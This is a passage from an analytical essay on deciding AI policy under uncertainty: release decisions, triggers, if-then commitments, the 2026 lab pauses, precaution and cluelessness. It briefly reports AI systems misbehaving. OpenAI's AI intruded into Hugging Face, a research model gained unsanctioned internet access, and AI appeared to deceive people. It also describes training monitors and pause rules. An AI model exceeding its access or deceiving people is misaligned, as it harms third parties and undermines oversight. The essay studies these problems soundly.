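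A developer might have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never recall. If publication has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 10, and a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, its expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, so a developer that had to decide today should not publish.

Now suppose the developer can spend 2 on a year of further tests. If the model is dangerous, the tests reveal it with probability *s*. They never give a false alarm. If the developer publishes only when there is no warning, the expected value is

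9 − 10(1 − *s*) − 2 = 7 − 10(1 − *s*)

| Chance that tests reveal a danger (*s*) | Value of waiting | Value of publishing now | Value of never publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | 0 |

Waiting is better than publishing now if *s* is above 0.2, and better than never publishing if *s* is above 0.3. Good tests justify a risk that the developer should otherwise refuse, but waiting only adds to the loss if the tests are poor.

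False alarms reduce the gain. If *s* is 0.8 but the tests also raise an alarm for a fifth of safe models, and the developer then gives up, the value of waiting falls from 5 to 3.2. The developer would also have to estimate *s*, which is difficult. METR's reviewers, for example, were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment.

### Writing a signpost and a trigger

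Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make governments revise plans based on slow AI progress: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. People could argue for months about whether either had happened, so a government would have to define them more precisely. The table gives an invented example.

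| | Long software projects | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Share of two-week projects that AI completes without help | Share of research tasks that AI mostly carries out |
| Who measures it | A public institute, with ten new projects each quarter | Inspectors, from a sample of work at leading developers |
| Trigger | Five of the ten | Over 50 percent in two successive quarters |
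| Response | Ministers review every policy that assumes slow progress | Developers report their progress monthly |
| Deadline | 30 days | 14 days |

The institute would need new tests, because METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, and two working weeks is about 80 hours. Ten projects is also a small sample. An AI that can complete half of such projects would complete fewer than five of the ten, and so miss the trigger, in 38 percent of quarters. One that can complete only 30 percent would still set off the trigger in 15 percent of quarters. Lowering the trigger to four projects would cut the misses to 17 percent but raise the false alarms to 35 percent. Using more projects would reduce both errors but cost more.

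Whether a trigger for automated AI research goes off depends on what inspectors count. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. A trigger based on how much of the code AI writes would have gone off, but one based on who decides which experiments to run might not have.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before the model goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can follow data on jobs and wages, but governments need years to set up benefits and training schemes, so they have to start before those data change.

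Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of hard benchmarks, but no single result changed policy much. When AI reaches a threshold, people dispute what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, instead wants public bodies to have restrictions that activate automatically, but has not tested the proposal.

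Automatic responses make most sense when time is short and stopping is easy to reverse. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI designed its new monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Because pausing is the default, disagreement about what the alarm means doesn't delay the response. A new law is much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to have people review the evidence first.

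### If-then commitments for AI

AI companies began adopting triggers of their own in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards aren't ready.

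Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model's ability to give a malicious person with no relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. If a model has this ability, the developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such help from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. Since tests are imperfect, the developer can act early, when a model seems close to the trigger.

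People who expect the ability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment, because it requires safeguards only once the ability appears and little more than testing before then. But Karnofsky doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing towards large profits. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it.

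Both the triggers and the promises proved weaker than developers had hoped. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it explained that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes also records that one set of tests in 2024 was not designed to establish the buffer its policy called for, because Anthropic could not confidently predict one with its methods.

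Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025, even though it was unsure whether they were necessary. But uncertainty about a threshold makes it harder to persuade others to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

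The February rewrite also dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not follow, but warns that others may use the change as an excuse. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but outsiders can't plan around a commitment that a company may rewrite when keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

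Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish one. Companies keep revising these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version since February. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

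The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing a commitment in 2020 would have demanded a pause if AI appeared to deceive people, and that AI has since appeared to do so. A defender of the companies could reply that a warning sign can seem more alarming before people can study it. But a developer can make that excuse at every threshold, so it should write down in advance what evidence would justify carrying on.

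### When does the correction come in time?

People can correct a plan as events unfold only if a warning sign appears before the harm, they interpret it correctly, someone has the authority to act, and the response takes effect before the situation changes too much. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why these conditions are hard to meet together. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

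A technology can become hard to replace before strong evidence of its harm arrives, even when there is an early sign, as happened with leaded petrol. Several workers died in 1924 at plants that made the lead additive. In 1926, a committee advising the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, partly because it had little evidence about long-term exposure. By the time strong evidence of wider harm arrived decades later, carmakers had designed engines around the fuel and refineries had invested in producing it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

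Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers, and a hospital can drop a faulty AI system if its staff still know how to work without one. Being able to correct mistakes is worth paying for, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Hospitals often buy such systems to save on staff, so keeping the old skills uses up part of the saving.

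The AI pauses of 2026 met some of the four conditions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July, which OpenAI later traced to its own AI. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Some work stayed on hold longer. OpenAI had determined that its Astra models "may have" a critical level of hacking ability, and treated that possibility as enough to require its strictest security.

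OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company had the authority to act and did so before any catastrophe. But both times it was responding to a safeguard that had already failed, and the July failure had harmed another company. The August measures did not prevent the September failure, though they may have helped staff respond to it. Waiting for failures to reveal weaknesses is reasonable only while the failures are small.

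On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by then. Acting before an incident gives the company more time, an advantage over OpenAI's pauses. But Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress.

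Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and has no authority over its competitors. The estimate is rough, since the group's model had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. It also measures only the delay to dangerous capabilities, so six weeks of security work could still be valuable if it prevented someone from stealing the next model's weights.

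Amodei wants governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would provide the authority that a single company lacks, but governments would still have to interpret the tests correctly and act quickly. Amodei says AI is advancing much faster than political institutions usually move.

### Surprises that no signpost covers

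Planners can choose signposts only for dangers that someone has thought of. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies should therefore rely less on predicting and preventing particular dangers (anticipation) and more on the ability to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them (resilience). Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. For other dangers, Wildavsky preferred resources with many uses, such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity.

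Suppose one of 20 equally likely dangers will strike and do damage of 100. A government can afford either to prevent any five of them or to build general emergency services that halve the damage from any of the 20. Preventing five at random leaves an expected loss of 75, while the emergency services leave 50. Prevention is better only if forecasters have more than an even chance of including the danger that strikes among their five. Their chance is lower if that danger might be one nobody has listed.

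Mengesha finds that AI companies' frameworks concentrate on prevention and contain little about what happens if it fails. Other fields have arrangements that the AI field could borrow. International health rules require governments to report possible emergencies within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for rating accidents, so they don't have to agree on definitions during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify, because a cyberattack might also disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. But some preparations work whatever the cause. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can keep treating patients whether a hacker, a software fault or an AI agent has shut down its computers.

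Resilience depends on enough surviving to make recovery possible. Backups don't help if they depend on the same faulty model as the systems they replace, and emergency services can't contain a harm that spreads faster than they can respond. Wildavsky's case for learning from mistakes also assumes that people survive them and can still change course. Human extinction, or a permanent loss of control to AI, would leave nobody able to change course, so prevention would have to work the first time.

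## Does ignorance of the future favour restraint or going ahead?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people should act cautiously when they can't see far ahead, because some mistakes leave nobody able to correct them. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had given people the power to do harm well beyond what they could predict. When one forecast was hopeful and another gloomy, he wanted decision-makers to give the gloomy one more weight. In his view, people may gamble with much of what they have, but never with the survival of humanity, however large the potential gain.

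Jonas's argument for restraint depends on the two possible errors being unequal. A government that holds back a safe technology loses some years of benefits but can allow it later, whereas allowing a fatal one can't be undone. This difference doesn't depend on a precise probability, so the argument can hold even where forecasters have no skill. But applying it requires some way of deciding which dangers to take seriously, because anyone can make up a story in which a harmless technology ends the world. Holding back can also cause irreversible harm, as when people die waiting for a medicine.

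### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a similar idea, the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners, went further. It called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect aren't fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

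Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. Approving a new drug may threaten people's health, and so may refusing to approve it. In his view, people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

A rough calculation shows how large the overlooked risks could be for AI. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI led to medicines that prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 620,000 more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to lower the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 13,000 to save as many lives on average. If the medicines prevented a quarter of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 530. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk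 of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so the delay would have to remove about a fiftieth of that risk in the first case and half of it in the second. Someone who accepts their low estimate could still favour a well-used year of delay if the medicines prevented 1 percent of deaths, but would find it hard to defend if they prevented a quarter.

Sunstein did accept a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes: when governments can't assign probabilities, they should pay special attention to the worst case, while also counting what the precautions cost. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner borrowed three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls for when it is reasonable to focus on the worst case. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead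 to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic.

An AI catastrophe arguably meets the first and last of Rawls's conditions, but the condition about gains is harder to meet. People who are content with life as it is may care little about what advanced AI could add, but a patient with an incurable disease may care about it more than anything else, and no forecast would settle that disagreement.

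### When the worst case dominates the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical reason to worry about extreme outcomes in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much people should give up today to guarantee people in the future one more unit of income. Extra income matters more to the poor, so the answer depends on how likely people in the future are to be very poor. Weitzman showed that when people have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, the resulting probability distribution has a heavy tail, and the amount they should give up can be infinite. He called this the dismal theorem.

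A simplified version uses the Pareto distribution. Suppose the chance that income falls to 1/x of today's level or lower is x^(−1.5), and that an extra pound is worth x² times as much to someone whose income has fallen that far. If X is the worst fall that the analyst includes, the average value of a certain future pound is

∫ x² × 1.5x^(−2.5) dx = 3(√X − 1)

with the integral running from 1 to X.

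| Worst fall in income included | Chance of a fall at least that bad | Value today of a certain future pound |
|---|---|---|
| To a hundredth | 1 in 1,000 | £27 |
| To a ten-thousandth | 1 in a million | £297 |
| To a millionth | 1 in a billion | £2,997 |

The value keeps rising as the analysis includes deeper falls, because their severity grows faster than their probability shrinks. Stopping at a fall to a hundredth rather than a millionth changes the answer by a factor of more than 100, and nobody has data on either.

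William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. In the example, an exponent of 3 instead of 1.5 gives a value of £3, even with no limit on how bad things can get. Weitzman accepted that a real analysis has to cap the loss, and that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. He also mentioned runaway computer systems as another possible catastrophe, though he worried more about the climate. If the theorem justifies unlimited spending on each of several dangers, a government can't use it to divide a budget among them. A ban on advanced AI could also have a heavy tail, for example by leaving the world less able to stop a pandemic. So Weitzman's result is a good reason to keep extreme outcomes in the calculation, but it doesn't show which policy to adopt.

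### Who has to give reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning when the probabilities are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs whatever they give up by believing. When billions of lives are at stake, an estimated risk of 1 percent seems to justify stopping AI development, even if the estimate has no method behind it. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

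*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives examples of government overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into private messages. It later backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In both cases the danger was real, but the restrictions would have fallen mostly on people who weren't causing it.

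A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and societies place it differently for different activities. A prosecutor has to prove that a defendant is guilty, but a drug company has to show that its medicine is safe before selling it. Few people think the drug rule is illiberal. Selling an untested medicine or releasing a dangerous AI model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they can reasonably reject it too. Public justification alone therefore doesn't favour going ahead. It also rules out restrictions whose reasons the public can't examine, which is a practical problem when the best evidence is private, as much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's pace of research is.

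### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive gradually as businesses reorganise around it, much as factories took decades to make good use of electricity. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They believe people can remain in control of AI, and they worry more about what people will do with it than about a superintelligence.

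Policies that protect against one of these futures can make the other worse. Licences for powerful models and bans on publishing their weights might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, the same measures concentrate power and make many businesses depend on a few models, so that one flaw affects them all. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They sort measures for resilience into four groups.

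| Aim | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, openness by developers | Still helpful |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still helpful |
| Wider access | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

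They recommend pursuing all four for now, the last group cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, and a reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The first three groups meet both conditions, but open models don't, and a government can't change course after a developer has published the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that banning open models also fails, because a ban does harm if AI is normal. That seems right, but their rule then excludes both allowing and banning open models, so a government has to judge which harm would be worse and which it could undo.

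They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations ruled out a collision. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, since nobody could establish today that it won't happen. The distinction helps to show which research is worth funding, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do in the meantime. Astronomers had seven years to watch YR4, but nobody knows whether researchers will understand misalignment before developers build a system capable of doing great harm.

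The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) rejects giving speculative risks a lower priority. It also disputes the claim that adoption is slow where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts mostly still use simple statistical tools to make predictions about people. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that AI companies are the boldest of all and can use a new model for research as soon as they have it.

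### Where the two sides stood in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and accepted its economic argument, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He was much more worried about AI's help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which he thought might justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied, in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that three features make a policy extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger its justification must be. By this standard they saw little wrong with voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

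Their second feature fits misuse, where a criminal uses a company's tool to do harm, but it fits misalignment badly. When an AI system does harm that nobody intended, the company that built it is the obvious party to hold responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that limiting access to the best models gains at most a few months, because openly available models are only a few months behind. They would rather put the effort into AI-assisted security tests for hospitals, schools and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they admitted that the US government has neglected such work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This weakens their case against restrictions, because a few extra months could matter a great deal if the defences aren't ready, but only if someone uses the time to build them.

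By September the disagreement had narrowed in one respect. Narayanan saw no sign in Anthropic's published data that an intelligence explosion was near, and expected people to remain a bottleneck in research because much of their work is hard to specify as a task. Narayanan welcomed this bottleneck because it keeps people in control. But people could lose that control if AI systems improved themselves in a fully closed loop, and Narayanan suggested that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan had similarly said that the "normal technology" framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement.

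So even the best-known critics of restraint can name something they might restrain, though people disagree about how near it is. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Some politicians want much broader limits. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A rule against closed loops would restrict developers far less than that, because they could carry on with other research as long as people stayed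 involved.

People who think AI is abnormal need not favour restraint. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning because effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual, but it accepts that their policies may be right. If AI is unusually powerful, it becomes more dangerous to slow down one's own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. The essay *Radical Optionality*, also published by the research group LawAI, starts from deep uncertainty about AI and concludes that governments should now build the capacity to regulate it. Because this capacity takes years to build, a government that waits until it knows how to regulate AI won't yet be able to do so.

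### Should effects that nobody can foresee count?

People on both sides assume they can compare policies by their consequences. The philosopher James Lenman questioned this in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In one of his examples, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. The example is extreme, but almost any action has effects of this kind. Delaying someone by a minute can change when they conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. That child's life then affects others for as long as there are people. People can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, people have almost no idea which actions are right.

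A natural reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, since sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but killing her might equally lead to a different one. Lenman doubted that people are entitled to treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended the reply for some cases but not others.

In the easier cases, which she calls simple cluelessness, nobody has any reason to expect the unknown effects to favour one choice over the other. Someone who helps a stranger across the road might delay a driver and change who is born, but so might someone who doesn't help. The unknown effects may be a million times larger than the foreseeable benefit, but they add the same amount to the expected value of both choices, so the choice with the greater foreseeable benefit has the higher expected value.

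Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because people have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect how large the population becomes. There are serious arguments that this is good in the long run and serious arguments that it is bad. Suppose the foreseeable benefit of an action is 1, and its long-run effect will be either +100 or −100. If *p* is the chance that the effect is good, the expected value is

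1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 99

If *p* is exactly 50 percent, the result is 1, as in the simple case. But if the evidence only places *p* between 40 and 60 percent, the result could be anything from −19 to 21. The foreseeable benefit is small compared with that range, so nobody can say whether the action is good on balance.

AI policy often looks more like the bed nets than like crossing the road. Limits on open models might keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but they might also weaken defenders and give a few companies too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. This uncertainty is a problem for their own proposals too.

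Anthony DiGiovanni extended the argument to unawareness in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). He considers someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, at all times and places. Nobody has thought of many of the consequences of such a person's choices, and people can describe others only vaguely, such as "AI develops good values". DiGiovanni argues that an honest estimate of the total must therefore be a very wide range, and that the ranges for different strategies overlap so much that none is better than another. In his view, the unknown outcomes can't simply cancel out, because the outcomes people have thought of aren't a fair sample of the rest.

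This conclusion applies equally to restraint and going ahead, because pausing AI development and racing to build AI both have consequences that nobody has imagined. Many people will object that DiGiovanni's argument seems to leave an impartial person with no reason to prefer preventing a nuclear war to starting one. That is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but it doesn't identify one. The argument also leaves other reasons for action in place, such as duties to particular people. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, suggest setting aside the effects whose balance nobody can judge and deciding on the rest. The answer can depend on how people group the effects, but the method is close to what governments already do.

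### Effects that wear off

Longtermism is the view that the best actions are mostly those that improve the very distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks how long an improvement is likely to last before something else undoes it. For example, a revolution may overturn a new constitution, and a civilisation that survives one threat may fall to the next.

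If an effect has a chance *r* of being undone each year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^t. An improvement worth 1 a year while it lasts is then worth 1/*r* in total.

| Yearly chance of being undone | Survives 5 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Total value, in years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 |
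| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | practically zero | 10 |

If a benefit fades by 1 percent a year, its total over an endless future equals only a century of benefit at the starting level. The case for acting on the far future therefore depends on finding effects that persist. Some longtermists think AI could produce them, for instance by helping a government make itself impossible to overthrow.

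Nobody knows the yearly chance, and the uncertainty favours the longtermist. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that it is 1 percent and a 1 percent chance that it is only 0.01 percent. The expected total is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 199, and about half of it comes from the unlikely case. If the population also grows enormously, for example by settling other planets, nearly all of the expected value can come from unlikely cases. Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value has a strong case for focusing on the far future, but that on some plausible views of the world the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about Pascal's wager is a strong objection to the case in that form.

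The objection that later events may undo a measure's effects has much less force against concern about the next few years. An effect with a 1 percent chance of being undone each year has about a 95 percent chance of lasting five years. A measure that cut the chance of everyone dying in that time by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8.2 million people on average, without counting anyone born later. People who give no weight to the distant future could still value that highly.

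The difficulty partly applies to near-term risks too. The calculation assumes that the measure lowers the risk, and complex cluelessness is partly doubt about whether it does. A strict impartialist also has to count the measure's effects after the five years. But a government whose main duty is to protect people now alive can give those later effects less weight. It also has some evidence about the next few years, such as tests of current models, and will soon find out whether its short-range forecasts were right.

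### What each side would have to show

People who want restraint would have to describe how an activity could lead to irreversible harm, in steps that others can examine. They would also have to show that restraint lowers the risk instead of moving the work to a less careful developer. Forecasters expected Anthropic's six-week training delay to have only a tiny effect, which suggests that one company's restraint may achieve little. Finally, they would have to say what evidence would lift the restriction. Otherwise, a precaution against an unproven danger could last indefinitely, because the absence of a disaster would not show whether the precaution had worked or the danger had never existed.

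People who want to go ahead would have to show that harm would appear while still small enough to correct, and that someone would then have the authority and means to correct it. For published weights, this means showing that the model is safe before release. If they rely on resilience, they would have to point to defences that already exist, with budgets and staff, rather than ones that governments ought to build. They would also have to say which benefits can't wait. The figures for new medicines show that how long a delay is justified depends heavily on whether AI would soon prevent 1 percent of deaths or a quarter of them.

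Restrictions can be hard to undo too. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would permanently expand the government's power over what people may build, publish and research. Jonas's point about unequal errors applies to restricting AI as well as to going ahead with it. The harder a step would be to reverse, the more evidence its supporters should have to produce, whether they want to publish a model's weights or create an agency that decides who may build models.
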